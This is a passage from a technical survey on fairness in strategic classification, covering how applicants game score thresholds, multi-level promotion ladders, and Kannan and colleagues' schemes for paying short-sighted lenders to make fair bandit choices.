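Once people can add more than 0.2, the strict fair rule is less fair than the ordinary one. The lenient fair rule is never less fair than the ordinary one, although it accepts everybody by the third row.

Estornell and colleagues prove the general version. They assume that the classifier's accuracy and the gap between the groups each have a single peak as the threshold rises, and that bigger changes to a score cost more. Under these assumptions, there is a range of gaming abilities for which the fair rule is less fair than the ordinary one if and only if the fair rule has the higher threshold.

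This happens because a strict rule narrows the gap by rejecting people just above the ordinary threshold, where the advantaged group is overrepresented. These people fall just below the new threshold, so they need the least gaming to pass it. The strict rule's one advantage is that, with enough gaming, it becomes more accurate than the ordinary rule, because unqualified people have to raise their scores more to pass.

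*Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the work, describes the same distinction in terms of who gains and who loses. The reversal happens when a classifier becomes fairer by excluding people from the advantaged group, but not when it does so by including more people.

In their 2021 paper, Estornell and colleagues tested the theory on three datasets: COMPAS records on reoffending, law students' bar exam results, and crime levels in American communities. With one feature at a time, the fair threshold was usually above the ordinary one, as the reversal requires. They then used all the ordinal features together, with three common types of classifier and two fairness algorithms, and simulated different amounts of gaming. Reversals were common in the law school and crime data, whichever classifier, algorithm and definition of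 fairness they used. Reversals were rare in the COMPAS data, partly because the features that best predicted reoffending were less closely tied to race.

These experiments show that real data often have the shape the theory needs, but not that people game in this way. The crime data describe whole communities rather than individuals, and it isn't obvious how a community would fake its average rent.

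*Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) argues that keeping the constraint secret leads to the rejection of qualified people. Protecting individuals instead of groups may not help either. If a decision-maker promises to treat similar people alike, a rejected applicant can try to resemble someone who was accepted. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) call this peer imitation in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*.

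### How both results can hold

Higher thresholds cause the problem in one of these results and lower thresholds in the other. The results are compatible because they concern different outcomes and different rules. Estornell and colleagues measure the gap between the groups' acceptance rates after gaming, when the decision-maker moves one threshold that applies to everyone. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh measure how many people become qualified when the decision-maker moves the two groups' thresholds in opposite directions.

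A lender could face both problems. If it raises a common threshold, people in the advantaged group may game the score to qualify again, which reopens the gap. If it lowers the threshold, the gap stays small, but some people who would have improved may find it easier to game the score. In the earlier table, the share of unqualified people who improve falls from 73% to 48% when the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.4.

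Which problem matters more depends partly on how many applicants can improve. If few can, a lenient rule prevents little improvement. If many can, the lender needs to know which side of the peak its threshold is on, and that is hard to tell from scores that already include gaming.

### When gaming costs one group more

So far both groups could game equally well. Now suppose people in group A can add up to 0.2 to their scores before gaming costs more than they are willing to spend, while people in group B can add only 0.1, perhaps because group A can afford better coaching. Suppose also that everyone with an honest score of 0.5 or more is qualified.

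With a single threshold of 0.65, the decision-maker accepts people in group A with honest scores of 0.45 or more and people in group B with honest scores of 0.55 or more. It therefore accepts some unqualified people from group A and rejects some qualified people from group B. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would remove the errors in group B but accept more unqualified people from group A, while raising it to 0.7 would remove the errors in group A but reject more qualified people from group B.

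Where the law allows separate thresholds, setting them at 0.7 and 0.6 would remove the mistakes. But qualified people with honest scores between 0.5 and their group's threshold would have to game their scores to be classified correctly.

In *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022), Keswani and Celis note earlier findings that minority groups often have a harder time changing their features. They propose designing classifiers to reduce that difficulty for the disadvantaged group. Diana and colleagues, in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024), also let the difficulty of gaming differ by group, but they aim to minimize the worst-off group's errors. Unlike requiring equal error rates, this goal gives the decision-maker no reason to judge one group less accurately just to match another.

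### Limiting the gap in incentives

If equalising outcomes can make incentives less equal, a regulator could target the incentives directly. Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, work out how much the decision-maker would lose by this. In their model, a score is a weighted sum of features such as education and occupation. An outside body chooses the features it wants people to work on, and the decision-maker has to keep the difference between the groups' efforts on those features below some limit. The groups can differ in how hard it is for them to change their features and in how much they know about the weights, which people infer from the results of others in their group. Work on one feature can also improve another.

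With a single feature and full information, each person's effort is the feature's weight divided by their group's cost. If the weight is 0.6 and the cost is 1 in group A and 2 in group B, the efforts are 0.6 and 0.3, a difference of 0.3. If the limit on this difference is 0.1, the decision-maker has to cut the weight to 0.2, which reduces the efforts to 0.2 and 0.1.

The rule is now fairer by this measure, and both groups try less hard. With several features, the decision-maker could instead move weight towards those that both groups find about equally easy to improve. But a rule that gives every feature a weight of zero also meets any limit, so the constraint doesn't guarantee anyone much reason to improve.

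Efthymiou and colleagues proved upper bounds on how much a given limit can reduce accuracy. They also calculated the actual loss for people in the Adult census data, divided in turn by age, country and education. The features to encourage were education, occupation and type of employer. Accuracy fell most when people were divided by education, and it recovered slowly as the limit loosened, because the features to encourage were close to the ones that separated the groups. When the groups also differed in how much effort it took to change features, the tightest limits reduced accuracy for all three divisions, but it recovered much faster for age and country.

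On Taiwanese credit data, the bounds that accounted for the constraint's shape were fairly close to the actual losses, while the more general bounds were far too high. Both experiments calculated people's efforts from the model's formula, so they measure the loss from the constraint if people respond as the formula predicts.

A regulator might object only when the disadvantaged group has the weaker incentive. This one-sided constraint is much harder to compute with, so Efthymiou and colleagues replace it with a stricter but easier one and bound the further loss this causes.

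### Why the time horizon matters

The people being scored have so far considered only the next decision. A myopic person who can pass today's threshold by gaming or by improving chooses whichever takes less effort, usually gaming. But a student who cheats on one exam has to cheat again on the next, while a student who learns the material still knows most of it. Someone who looks ahead may therefore prefer to improve, even if it takes more effort today. Here the people being scored are short-sighted, whereas in Kannan and colleagues' 2017 paper the lenders are.

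Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, model a person moving up and down a ladder of levels, such as a series of exams or increasingly valuable credit products. The person's state consists of their current level and their true skill, which the decision-maker can't see. In each round they choose how much to improve and how much to game. Then:

score = skill + improvement + gaming.

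A score that reaches the next level's threshold earns a promotion, and a score below the current level's threshold leads to relegation. In between, the person stays put. Each level above the lowest adds the same amount to the reward per round. Skill then changes as follows:

next skill = γ × (skill + improvement) + δ × (number of levels above the lowest).

γ is the share of skill that carries over from one round to the next, and δ is the boost from being at a higher level, which may offer better teaching or resources. Gaming adds nothing to skill. The person values a reward in the next round at β times the same reward now, so someone with a β of zero is completely myopic.

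One unit of improvement takes *c*⁺ of effort today. A share γ of it remains in the next round and saves the person γ*c*⁺ of effort then, which is worth βγ*c*⁺ to them now. The net effort for the unit is therefore (1 − βγ)*c*⁺. Huang and colleagues prove that if this exceeds *c*⁻, the effort a unit of gaming takes, the person never improves, whatever thresholds the decision-maker sets.

For example, let improvement cost 0.8 per unit and gaming 0.4, and let 80% of skill survive each round.

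| Weight on the next round (β) | True cost of improvement | Cost of gaming | Can any thresholds lead this person to improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (myopic) | 0.80 | 0.40 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.40 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.40 | Yes, if chosen well |

The switch comes at β = 0.625. Patience isn't enough if skills fade quickly. If only 40% of skill survived each round, even someone who cared about the next round as much as this one would face a true cost of 0.48 and would never improve.

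### Choosing the thresholds

For people who are patient enough, the right threshold is moderate. Huang and colleagues first consider a ladder with only two levels. If the threshold is very low, the leg-up alone keeps a person's skill above it once they are in, so people game their way up and then rely on the leg-up to stay there. If it is very high, maintaining the necessary skill takes more effort than it is worth, and people either game or give up.

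At thresholds between these extremes, people near the threshold improve. Towards the top of this range, people further away game, and those furthest away do nothing. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, the people nearest the threshold gamed instead, because improving takes a fixed amount of effort, which is a lot for someone who needs only a few points. Here the effort is proportional to the improvement, so people near the threshold can reach it with little effort, and the skill they gain lasts.

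On a longer ladder, Huang and colleagues recommend spacing the thresholds δ/(1 − γ) apart. If δ is 0.1 and γ is 0.8, the steps are 0.5. Someone with a skill of 1.0 who is two levels above the lowest loses 0.2 each round as skills fade and gains 0.2 from the leg-up, so they can stay there with no further effort. If the steps were smaller, people could game their way up and rely on the leg-up to raise their skill to the threshold. If the steps were larger, people would have to keep working to stay at the same level.

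The main theorem is that, with this spacing, people will climb to any level without ever gaming if the rewards are large enough and the cost of gaming is high enough. In the example with a β of 0.8, each level must add at least 0.08 to the reward, and gaming must cost at least 0.38 per unit, just below its actual cost of 0.40. Without a leg-up, any ladder can sustain only a limited amount of skill, because more skilled people lose more skill each round.

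The promise of unlimited progress depends on every promotion bringing the same extra leg-up and on knowing how patient people are. In one simulation, Huang and colleagues overestimated patience (β) by 10% when designing the ladder. The decision-maker's payoff fell by a third, and 28% of people were gaming at the end. Overestimating how much skill survives by 10% led everyone to game. Underestimating either by 10% barely reduced the payoff, so it is safer to assume that people are impatient and forgetful.

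### Does honesty pay in the long run?

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) presents a companion model with uncertain decisions. The state is again a person's level and skill, and the actions are again gaming and improvement. Skills fade, but there is no leg-up. At each level, a classifier estimates the chance that the person is good enough, and makes no decision if the estimate is too uncertain. For instance, when the estimate is 90%, it promotes the person 58% of the time, demotes them 6%, and leaves them at the same level 36%.

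A myopic person in this model only games, because gaming raises the current score with less effort than improving does. Huang and colleagues therefore compare a person who never games with one who never improves, each otherwise doing whatever is best for the current round. The thresholds rise in steps small enough that even someone with no skill finds the first one worth attempting. Although skill fades, the person who never games always keeps enough of it for the next step to be worthwhile.

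On such a ladder, the honest person spends most of their time at or near the top. The dishonest person's skill fades to nothing, and they stay near the highest level at which someone with no skill would still game. If the steps are small enough, the honest person also has the higher average payoff, even though each unit of improvement takes more effort than a unit of gaming. This may not hold if gaming takes far less effort than improvement or if the rewards are very large.

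These theorems compare averages over an unlimited number of rounds, with no discounting. They show that honesty can be the better strategy in the long run, but a myopic person would still game in every round because they never consider the long run.

The simulations also favor improvement. In the main ones, improvement costs 0.80 per unit and gaming costs 0.75, so people gain little by gaming. When simulated people chose at random between improving and gaming in each round, improving less than about 30% of the time could be counterproductive, while improving more than about 40% of the time usually kept them at the top. Huang and colleagues also trained a program to find the best mix over 2,500 rounds. It sometimes chose more improvement than gaming, especially when the steps were small.

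### What is unknown about fairness on a ladder

Neither of these models has a group fairness constraint. In the first paper, Huang and colleagues argue that their goal already gives groups with different starting points equal long-run outcomes, because it requires everyone to reach the top regardless of initial skill. This holds only if the groups are alike in other ways.

Suppose that β and γ are both 0.8 and gaming costs 0.4 in both groups, but improvement costs 0.8 in group A and 1.5 in group B. The true cost of improvement is then 0.29 in group A and 0.54 in group B. The same ladder could lead everyone in group A to improve and nobody in group B. The same split appears if the costs are equal but people in group B have a β of 0.5, perhaps because they need the money sooner. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the risk to groups with high costs. In the second paper they leave fairness as an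 open question, and add that skills may fade faster in some groups than in others.

The effect of a requirement such as equal promotion rates is therefore unknown. The requirement might lower some of group B's thresholds, and steps that are too small encourage gaming, so it could discourage improvement as it did in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model. But people promoted under the requirement would get the leg-up sooner, which might leave them more skilled even if they had gamed to get there. The outcome would depend on how much people learn from a promotion they weren't ready for, which neither model was built to measure.

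## Paying short-sighted decision-makers to be fair when the payer sees everything

In the ladder models, the people being scored may be short-sighted, whereas in the 2017 model by Kannan and colleagues, the lenders and hosts may be, and the applicants don't respond at all.

A platform has reasons to care how its users choose. Discrimination by hosts has brought Airbnb bad publicity, and American law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. On a site like Prosper, the platform must give those reasons, even though many separate lenders made the decisions.

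### The payment model

In each round, a lender picks one of *k* arms and gets a return between 0 and 1. Nobody knows the arms' true expected returns, so the lender relies on estimates from past rounds. The platform can offer a payment for each arm, and the lender picks the arm with the highest

estimated return + payment.

The platform pays only for the arm the lender picks. If two arms tie, the lender takes the one with the larger payment. All lenders see the same records and choose the same way, so Kannan and colleagues treat them as a single lender.

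In the *classic* case, each arm is one person who applies in every round and whose expected return never changes. The lender estimates this return by averaging the person's past returns.

In the *contextual* case, each arm is a group. In each round, one new applicant arrives from each group, with features such as income and years of employment. The main results cover the linear version, where an applicant's expected return is a weighted sum of *d* features. Each group has its own weights, which the lender estimates by regression on its earlier borrowers from that group.

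Separate weights matter when the same feature predicts different results in different groups. A test score may be weaker evidence of ability in a wealthy group whose members hire tutors. If a student's expected result is 0.6 times the score in that group and 0.8 times the score in another, a wealthy student who scores 0.8 has an expected result of 0.48. A student from the other group who scores 0.7 has an expected result of 0.56 and is the better candidate despite the lower score.

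### What counts as fair

Kannan and colleagues take their definition of fairness from Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*. Nobody may have a better chance of being chosen than someone whose true expected return is at least as high. In symbols, for any two applicants *i* and *j* in the same round,

P(choose *i*) > P(choose *j*) only if μ*ᵢ* > μ*ⱼ*,

where μ is the true expected return. With probability at least 1 − δ, this has to hold in every round, where δ is a small number that the platform sets. Two applicants with the same expected return must therefore have the same chance.

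A lender who always picks the highest estimate can easily break this rule. The lender with two regular customers, who repay 90% and 60% of the time, broke it by abandoning the better one after a single default. It can also happen with less bad luck. If two customers are equally good, their observed repayment rates will usually differ a little, and the lender gives every loan to the one with the higher rate.

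Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem either. Many standard learning algorithms choose the arm with the highest *plausible* return, to learn about arms they have seldom tried. Such an algorithm would pick an applicant with an estimate of 0.50, give or take 0.30, over one with an estimate of 0.62, give or take 0.05, even though the first may well be worse. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) point out in a follow-up paper, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, that many people can be passed over in this way, even though the share of rounds in which it happens falls towards zero.

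The follow-up paper calls the definition *weakly meritocratic*. It forbids favouring a worse applicant but doesn't require favouring a better one, so a lottery among all applicants is always fair.

### How this differs from fairness between groups

The other criteria in this literature compare rates across groups. A lender can satisfy Joseph and colleagues' definition and fail all of them.

Suppose one applicant from each group arrives each day and the lender can fund only one. Group A's applicant is equally likely to have an 80% or a 60% chance of repaying, and group B's is equally likely to have a 70% or a 50% chance. A lender who knew these chances and always picked the better applicant would be perfectly fair by this definition. Group B's applicant would get the loan only when their chance was 70% and the other applicant's was 60%.

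| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 75% | 25% |
| TPR | 79% | 29% |
| FPR | 67% | 19% |
| Share of accepted people who repay | 73% | 70% |

Group B's applicants get some protection, because the lender can't hold the group's lower average against an applicant from the group on days when that applicant is the better candidate.

But the definition takes expected returns as they are, whatever caused them. Kannan and colleagues say that it doesn't address injustice "outside the model". If past exclusion has left one group with lower expected returns, and the lender has no further information to tell that group's members apart, the definition allows the lender to favour the other group every time.

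In the earlier example of Coate and Loury's trap, employers' beliefs had left 50% of group A qualified, but only 20% of group B. A worker with a score of 0.7 was then 70% likely to be qualified in group A, but only 37% likely in group B. An employer who always preferred the group A worker to a group B worker with the same score would be fair by this definition, even though the groups differ only because of what employers believe about them.

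The definition also assumes that the recorded returns are accurate. If hosts rate guests from one group more harshly for the same behaviour, those guests will look worse than they are, and the platform will enforce fairness using biased ratings.

### A lottery among those who might be best

With full information, the platform sees every past return and every applicant's features, just as the lender does. It can therefore calculate the lender's estimates and how far each one might be from the truth. In the classic case, if the lender has chosen a person *n* times by round *t*, their *confidence interval* is

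estimate ± √( ln[(π(*t* + 1))² / 3δ] / 2*n* ),

where π is 3.14. With probability at least 1 − δ, every person's true expected return stays inside their interval in every round.

Say the lender's three regular applicants are Ana, Ben and Cal, and each interval is ±0.05.

| | Estimate | Interval | Chance in the lottery | Payment if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.62 | 0.57 to 0.67 | 50% | 0 |
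| Ben | 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 50% | 0.07 |
| Cal | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0% | None |

Ana's and Ben's intervals overlap, so Ben may be as good as Ana, or better. The platform must therefore give them equal chances, so it tosses a coin. If Ana wins, it offers nothing, because the lender will pick her anyway. If Ben wins, the platform offers 0.07 for choosing him and nothing for the others. Ben is then worth 0.62 to the lender, the same as Ana, and the tie goes to the person with the payment. The average cost is 0.035 per round.

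Cal's interval lies entirely below Ben's, so the platform can leave Cal out. A lottery among all three would also be fair, but the platform would have to pay an average of 0.13 per round, and would have to keep paying that forever if the estimates are about right.

Suppose a fourth applicant, Dan, has an estimate of 0.47 and an interval from 0.42 to 0.52. His interval overlaps Ben's but not Ana's, so the platform can be confident that Ana is better than Dan. It still has to give them the same chance, because Ben may be as good as Ana and Dan may be as good as Ben. The platform therefore has to *chain* the intervals together, starting with the person at the top and including everyone connected to them through a series of overlaps. It picks one member of the chain at random and pays the difference between the top estimate and that person's, which would be 0.15 for Dan.

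This also gives another chance to the better customer, whom the lender had abandoned after one default. With one observation each, the intervals are wide enough to cover every possible return, so both customers are in the chain. The better customer's estimate is 0 and the other's is 1. When the draw picks the better customer, the platform has to pay the lender 1, the most the lender could earn from a loan. There is a 90% chance that the customer repays, which would raise their average to 0.5 and limit the next payment for choosing them to at most 0.5.

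### Why the payments shrink

The overlapping intervals in a chain cover the distance from the top estimate down to anyone else's, so no payment can exceed the combined width of the intervals, which is at most *k* times the width of the widest one.

The intervals narrow as the lender gains experience. The platform draws from at most *k* people, so after *t* rounds the lender has chosen everyone still in the chain about *t*/*k* times or more. The width of an interval falls in proportion to 1/√*n*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is therefore about √(*k*/*t*), and

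payment in round *t* ≤ *k* × √(*k*/*t*) = √(*k*³/*t*).

The sum of 1/√*t* over *T* rounds is about 2√*T*, so the total cost is at most of order √(*k*³*T*). This bound is *sublinear*, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average cost per round falls towards zero.

| Arms | Rounds | √(*k*³*T*) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | 520 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 5,200 | 0.005 |
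| 10 | 10,000 | 3,200 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 0.03 |

The argument also requires that nobody who has left the chain can come back. Joseph and colleagues' algorithm ensures this by removing such people permanently. Kannan and colleagues rely on the same rule in their proof, but their published procedure recalculates the chain from scratch each round.

The cost can be much lower than the bound. If Ana's estimate stays 0.07 above Ben's, their intervals separate once each is narrower than ±0.035, and the lender then picks her every time without a payment. If two people are equally good, their intervals never separate and the platform keeps holding lotteries, but their averages converge, so each payment gets smaller.

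The lender's *regret*, the total return lost by not choosing the truly best arm in every round, is also of order √(*k*³*T*). As long as the intervals are valid, the best arm is always in the chain, and no arm in the chain can be worse than it by more than the combined width of the intervals. The limit on each round's payment therefore also limits that round's regret.

Payments and regret can still differ widely in a single round. Choosing the customer who repays 90% of the time cost the platform 1 but caused no regret, while choosing the other customer would have cost it nothing and caused a regret of 0.3.

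An interval may also be wrong, with probability at most δ, and the lender could then lose a lot in every round. This adds at most δ*T* to the expected cost and regret. With δ fixed at 5%, that term would grow in proportion to *T*. The platform therefore has to choose a smaller δ for a longer horizon, such as 1/√*T*, which widens the intervals only slightly.

### The price of waiting for proof

The *k*³ in the bound comes from the fairness requirement. Joseph and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every fair learner needs about *k*³ rounds before its average regret starts to fall. Without that requirement, a learner needs only about *k* rounds. With ten arms, that is roughly 1,000 rounds instead of 10.

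The proof uses *k* arms whose expected returns rise from about 1/3 to about 2/3 in steps of 1/(3*k*). Any two neighbours may be equal, so a fair learner has to treat them alike until it can tell them apart, which takes about *k*² observations of each arm. Until then the learner must choose at random among all *k* arms, so collecting those observations takes about *k*³ rounds. During those rounds the average return is about 1/2, while the best arm would give about 2/3. A myopic lender would therefore want an average payment of about 1/6 per round to choose at random.

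The waiting is a serious problem if the arms are individuals. With a δ of 5%, narrowing an interval to ±0.05 takes about 4,600 observations, and nobody takes out that many loans. The classic case makes more sense if each arm is a category of similar applicants, which Joseph and colleagues also suggest.

The contextual case avoids this because the lender learns from every borrower in a group. An applicant's interval then depends on how much the lender knows about people like them. If a group's past borrowers all had salaried jobs, the interval for a self-employed applicant will be wide. Kannan and colleagues show that the same lottery and payments, with intervals calculated from the regression, have a cost and regret of order *d*√(*k*³*T*), again leaving out logarithms. The chain changes with the applicants, so no group drops out of it permanently.

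That bound holds for any sequence of applicants, but the lender must still choose exactly one person from a pool that contains one member of each group. Kannan and colleagues defend this restriction because a small lender may have money for only one loan. In a follow-up paper, Joseph and colleagues call it unrealistic for hiring, where it makes people compete unnecessarily. They present fair algorithms that can accept several people at once, or everyone worth accepting, and that don't require data on anyone's group. These algorithms are designed for a decision-maker who wants to be fair, so they don't involve payments.

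### Where the payments come from

Paying myopic people to try other options is an older idea than using such payments for fairness. In *Incentivizing exploration* (2014), Peter Frazier, David Kempe and others consider a principal, such as an online shop, whose customers buy whatever looks best at the moment. A good camera with few reviews may then never get more. The principal can offer a discount on it, and each customer weighs the discount against the camera's expected quality, as the lender does with Ben.

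That principal wants the highest total reward, with later rewards counting for less. It lets customers choose freely in some rounds and pays them to make the best long-run choice in others, at random. If γ is the value of a reward in the next round compared with one now, the principal can secure a share ρ of the best possible total, while paying out at most a share *b* of that total, whenever

√*b* + √(1 − ρ) > √γ.

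Payments worth 25% of the best possible total are therefore enough to secure 75% of it, however patient the principal is.

The principal in the 2017 model wants fairness, and any gain in long-run returns is a by-product. Both goals require someone to try arms that may be better than they look, but they differ in how those arms can be chosen. Frazier and colleagues' principal can send a customer to whichever option it most wants to learn about, whereas a fair platform has to give everyone in the chain the same chance of being chosen.

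Platforms can also steer people by controlling what they see instead of paying them. In *Inducing Exploration in Service Platforms*, Bimpikis and Papanastasiou describe an example in which the first product's quality is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5 and the second's anything from −5 to 5. The first customer buys the first product and learns its quality. If the platform showed this result to the second customer, they would try the second product only if the first's quality was below 0. Instead, the platform hides the result and recommends the second product whenever the first's quality was below 1. The recommendation tells the customer only that the first product's quality is between −1 and 1. Both products then have an average expected quality of 0, so the customer is willing to try the second. This depends on the platform knowing more than its users, whereas in the full-information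 model the lender knows as much as the payer.

### Lenders who value money differently, or are prejudiced

The lottery works only if 0.07 in cash makes up for exactly 0.07 in estimated return. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) drops this assumption from Frazier and colleagues' model. A wealthy person may care less about a payment, and some people may not respond to one at all.

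If half the lenders value a payment at only half its face value, offering 0.07 for Ben persuades only the other half. Ben then gets 25% of the loans instead of 50%, which is unfair if he is as good as Ana. Doubling the offer would persuade all the lenders but overpay half of them. Han and colleagues find that the principal can do better if it has some evidence about who responds to money, such as a customer's past purchases.

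Lenders who ignore payments are harder to deal with. If they make up 20% of lenders and can't be identified, the platform could let Ben win 62.5% of the draws so that he gets half the loans. If they make up more than half of lenders, he would get less than half the loans even if he won every draw.

Prejudice would weaken the result more. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good, but lenders treat Ben's return as 0.10 lower than the records suggest. More data will bring their recorded averages together, but lenders will still subtract the 0.10. The platform would have to pay about 0.10 every time it drew Ben, or 0.05 per round on average, for as long as it wanted fair choices, so the total cost would grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

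So the sublinear bound applies to lenders whose mistakes come from too little data. The Airbnb study mentioned earlier does not establish how many hosts make mistakes for that reason. In later work on hiring subsidies, Junpei Komiyama and Shunya Noda also study whether payments can eventually end.

### Knowing how the lender thinks

The platform has to know both the lender's records and how the lender turns them into estimates. Kannan and colleagues assume simple averages in the classic case and a known regression method in the contextual one. A lender who gives more weight to recent loans might put Ben at 0.50 instead of 0.55, and would then turn down the 0.07 payment and choose Ana.

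The platform could add a safety margin, since overpaying for Ben doesn't make the lottery any less fair. *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (2024) describes the same trade-off between a payment too small to work and one that wastes money. But a margin of 0.01 in every lottery would cost up to 0.01*T* over *T* rounds, so the total would no longer be sublinear. The margin would have to shrink as the platform learned more about how lenders make their estimates.

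Liu, Maiti and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals*, show how much profit a principal can lose by not knowing exactly how agents respond to payments. In their example, three arms are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the principal. Without payment, 40% of agents pick the arm worth 0, and they switch to the best arm for a payment of Δ, between 0.70 and 0.71. The other 60% pick the arm worth 0.5 and switch only for more than Δ. Paying exactly Δ gives the principal at least 0.416 per round. Paying less attracts nobody and gives 0.3, while paying more attracts everyone and gives at most 0.3. A principal that can't determine Δ exactly therefore loses more than 0.1 in every round, so its regret is linear. Regret becomes sublinear if the principal knows how each type of agent responds, even without knowing which type will come next,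 or if agents respond gradually to larger payments.

The platform also needs lenders to be completely myopic. A lender who plans to return next month might choose Ben without a payment to learn more about him, which would distort the lottery's odds. Kannan and colleagues leave open how to handle lenders who care somewhat about the future. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) allows agents who sometimes experiment on their own, but its principal wants reward rather than fairness. A platform that sees only whom the lender chose faces an even harder problem, because it can't calculate the chain.

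### Applicants who respond

The analysis so far assumes that applicants can't change. If they could improve, the classic lottery would give a myopic applicant no reason to, because a person's chance in the current round depends only on past returns. An applicant who looked ahead would have a reason, since a better record might eventually push the others out of the chain. Cal would have no reason even if he looked ahead, because the lender will never choose him again and so will never find out that he has changed.

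Applicants in the contextual case can change their chances immediately by changing their features, but the reward is uneven. With Ana's and Ben's intervals as before, a third applicant whose interval is also ±0.05 would enter the chain by raising their estimate from 0.44 to 0.46, and their chance would rise from zero to one in three. Raising the estimate further, to 0.60, would take far more work and leave their chance unchanged. The applicant might also get from 0.44 to 0.46 by gaming.

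Borrowers' responses would also make the confidence intervals unreliable. If Ben's average is 0.55 after 5,000 loans and his true return then rises to 0.80, his average will be only 0.675 after another 5,000. The interval around that average is about ±0.035, which excludes his true return. The platform might therefore remove Ben from the chain just when he had become the better borrower.

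## Paying for fairness when the payer sees only who was chosen

A platform that could read the lender's records knew that Ben needed a payment of 0.07. An outside regulator may see much less. In Kannan and colleagues' *partial-information* model, the principal sees only its own past payments and whom the lender chose. It doesn't see who repaid, the lender's current estimates, or any applicant's features. The lender is still short-sighted, the applicants still don't respond to anything, and the definition of fairness is the same.

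Even a platform may be in this position, because part of what a host gets from a booking depends on the host's own tastes, which the platform has no record of.

### Why three applicants are so expensive

In the classic case, the same people apply in every round. At the start, the principal knows nothing about Ana, Ben and Cal. Any of them could be the best, so the only safe choice is to give all three the same chance.

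To do that, the principal must draw a name at random and be certain the lender will follow the draw. Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so as far as the principal knows, the lender's estimate could be 0 for Cal and 1 for Ana. The principal must therefore offer at least 1 more for choosing the person drawn than for choosing anyone else. Kannan and colleagues call such an offer *peaked*.

With the estimates from the earlier example (0.62, 0.55 and 0.30), the lender would follow the draw for payments of 0, 0.07 and 0.32, respectively. The principal pays 1 every time, even when it draws Ana, whom the lender would have chosen without payment.

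The principal also learns nothing about a lender's estimates from a peaked offer, because the lender accepts it whatever those estimates are. The principal therefore has to make another peaked offer in the second round and in every later round, so *T* rounds cost at least *T*.

A payment slightly below 1 can fail to make the lender fair. Suppose the principal offers 0.90 for lending to whoever it draws. Ana always returns exactly 0.10, Ben returns 0.09 or 0.11 with equal probability, and Cal always returns 1. Ana and Ben are equally good, so fairness requires that they have the same chance of a loan. If the principal draws Ana, she is worth 0.10 + 0.90 = 1 to the lender. This ties with Cal, and the lender breaks ties in favor of the person with the payment. If the principal draws Ben and his average so far is a little under 0.10, he is worth a little under 1, and the lender picks Cal. Ana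 then gets a third of the loans and Ben gets none.

There is at least a 25% chance that Ben's average is below 0.10, no matter how often the lender has chosen him. That chance is too high for any scheme that must be fair with a probability above 75%.

A similar example defeats any other offer below 1. For an offer of 0.60, Ana and Ben would need expected returns of 0.40. The principal can't avoid the bad example by studying the applicants first, because it has learned nothing about them from its peaked offers. Varying the size of the offer at random doesn't help either. The proof places Ana and Ben below Cal by exactly the largest margin that the principal is certain to offer. Ana then wins whenever the principal draws her, while Ben sometimes narrowly loses.

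The lender's regret also grows in proportion to *T*. If one applicant always repays and the other two never do, a permanent lottery gives two-thirds of the loans to people who default. A regulator that could fine the lender 1 for ignoring the draw could enforce this lottery without spending anything, since the fine would work as well as a payment of 1 and no lender would ever incur it. But the lender would still lose two-thirds of its possible return, and could never use what it had learned about its borrowers.

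### Two applicants are much cheaper

The counterexample works only because Cal is far ahead of Ana and Ben. If Ana and Ben were the only candidates, a tiny difference between their averages couldn't make the lender refuse a large payment for choosing one of them. If the lender did refuse, the person it turned down would have to be clearly worse than the other, and favouring the better person is fair.

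Kannan and colleagues use this in a simple scheme for two applicants. In each round, the principal tosses a coin and offers the winner's payment as

payment = *w*₁ + *w*₂, where *wᵢ* = 2√( ln[(π(*t* + 1))² / 3δ] / *nᵢ* ).

Here *nᵢ* is the number of times the lender has chosen person *i* before round *t*, so the principal can calculate the payment from selection counts alone. With probability at least 1 − δ, each estimate stays within *wᵢ*/2 of the true value. As long as the lender accepts the payment, each person has a 50% chance of being chosen. Once it refuses, the principal permanently stops paying, and the lender favours the better person from then on. The payment is more than twice the gap needed to establish who is better, and the extra margin keeps the order of the lender's estimates from reversing later.

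For the two customers who repay 90% and 60% of the time, with a δ of 5%, the formula gives payments above 1 at first, but the principal can cap them at 1 because that is always enough. The payments fall below 1 after about 540 rounds and reach 0.30 after about 7,900, when the lender starts refusing the payment for choosing the worse customer. By then the principal has spent about 3,900.

A platform with full information would spend about 120. It would pay only when it drew the worse customer, and then only 0.30, and it could stop after about 780 rounds.

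If the two customers are equally good, the payments never stop, but they keep shrinking. Their total grows in proportion to √*T*, up to logarithmic factors, where *T* is the number of rounds. The formula gives a total of about 4,500 for 10,000 rounds and about 59,000 for a million.

### Learning from refused payments

With three or more applicants, the principal can pay less if it tolerates a limited number of unfair rounds. It can then make offers that the lender might refuse, and use the refusals to learn which applicants to drop.

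In Kannan and colleagues' scheme, the principal keeps a list of applicants, which at first includes everyone. It also calculates a margin of error, *x*, from the selection counts, so that every listed person's estimate is probably within *x* of the truth. In each round it draws a name from the list and offers

4*x* × (number of people on the list).

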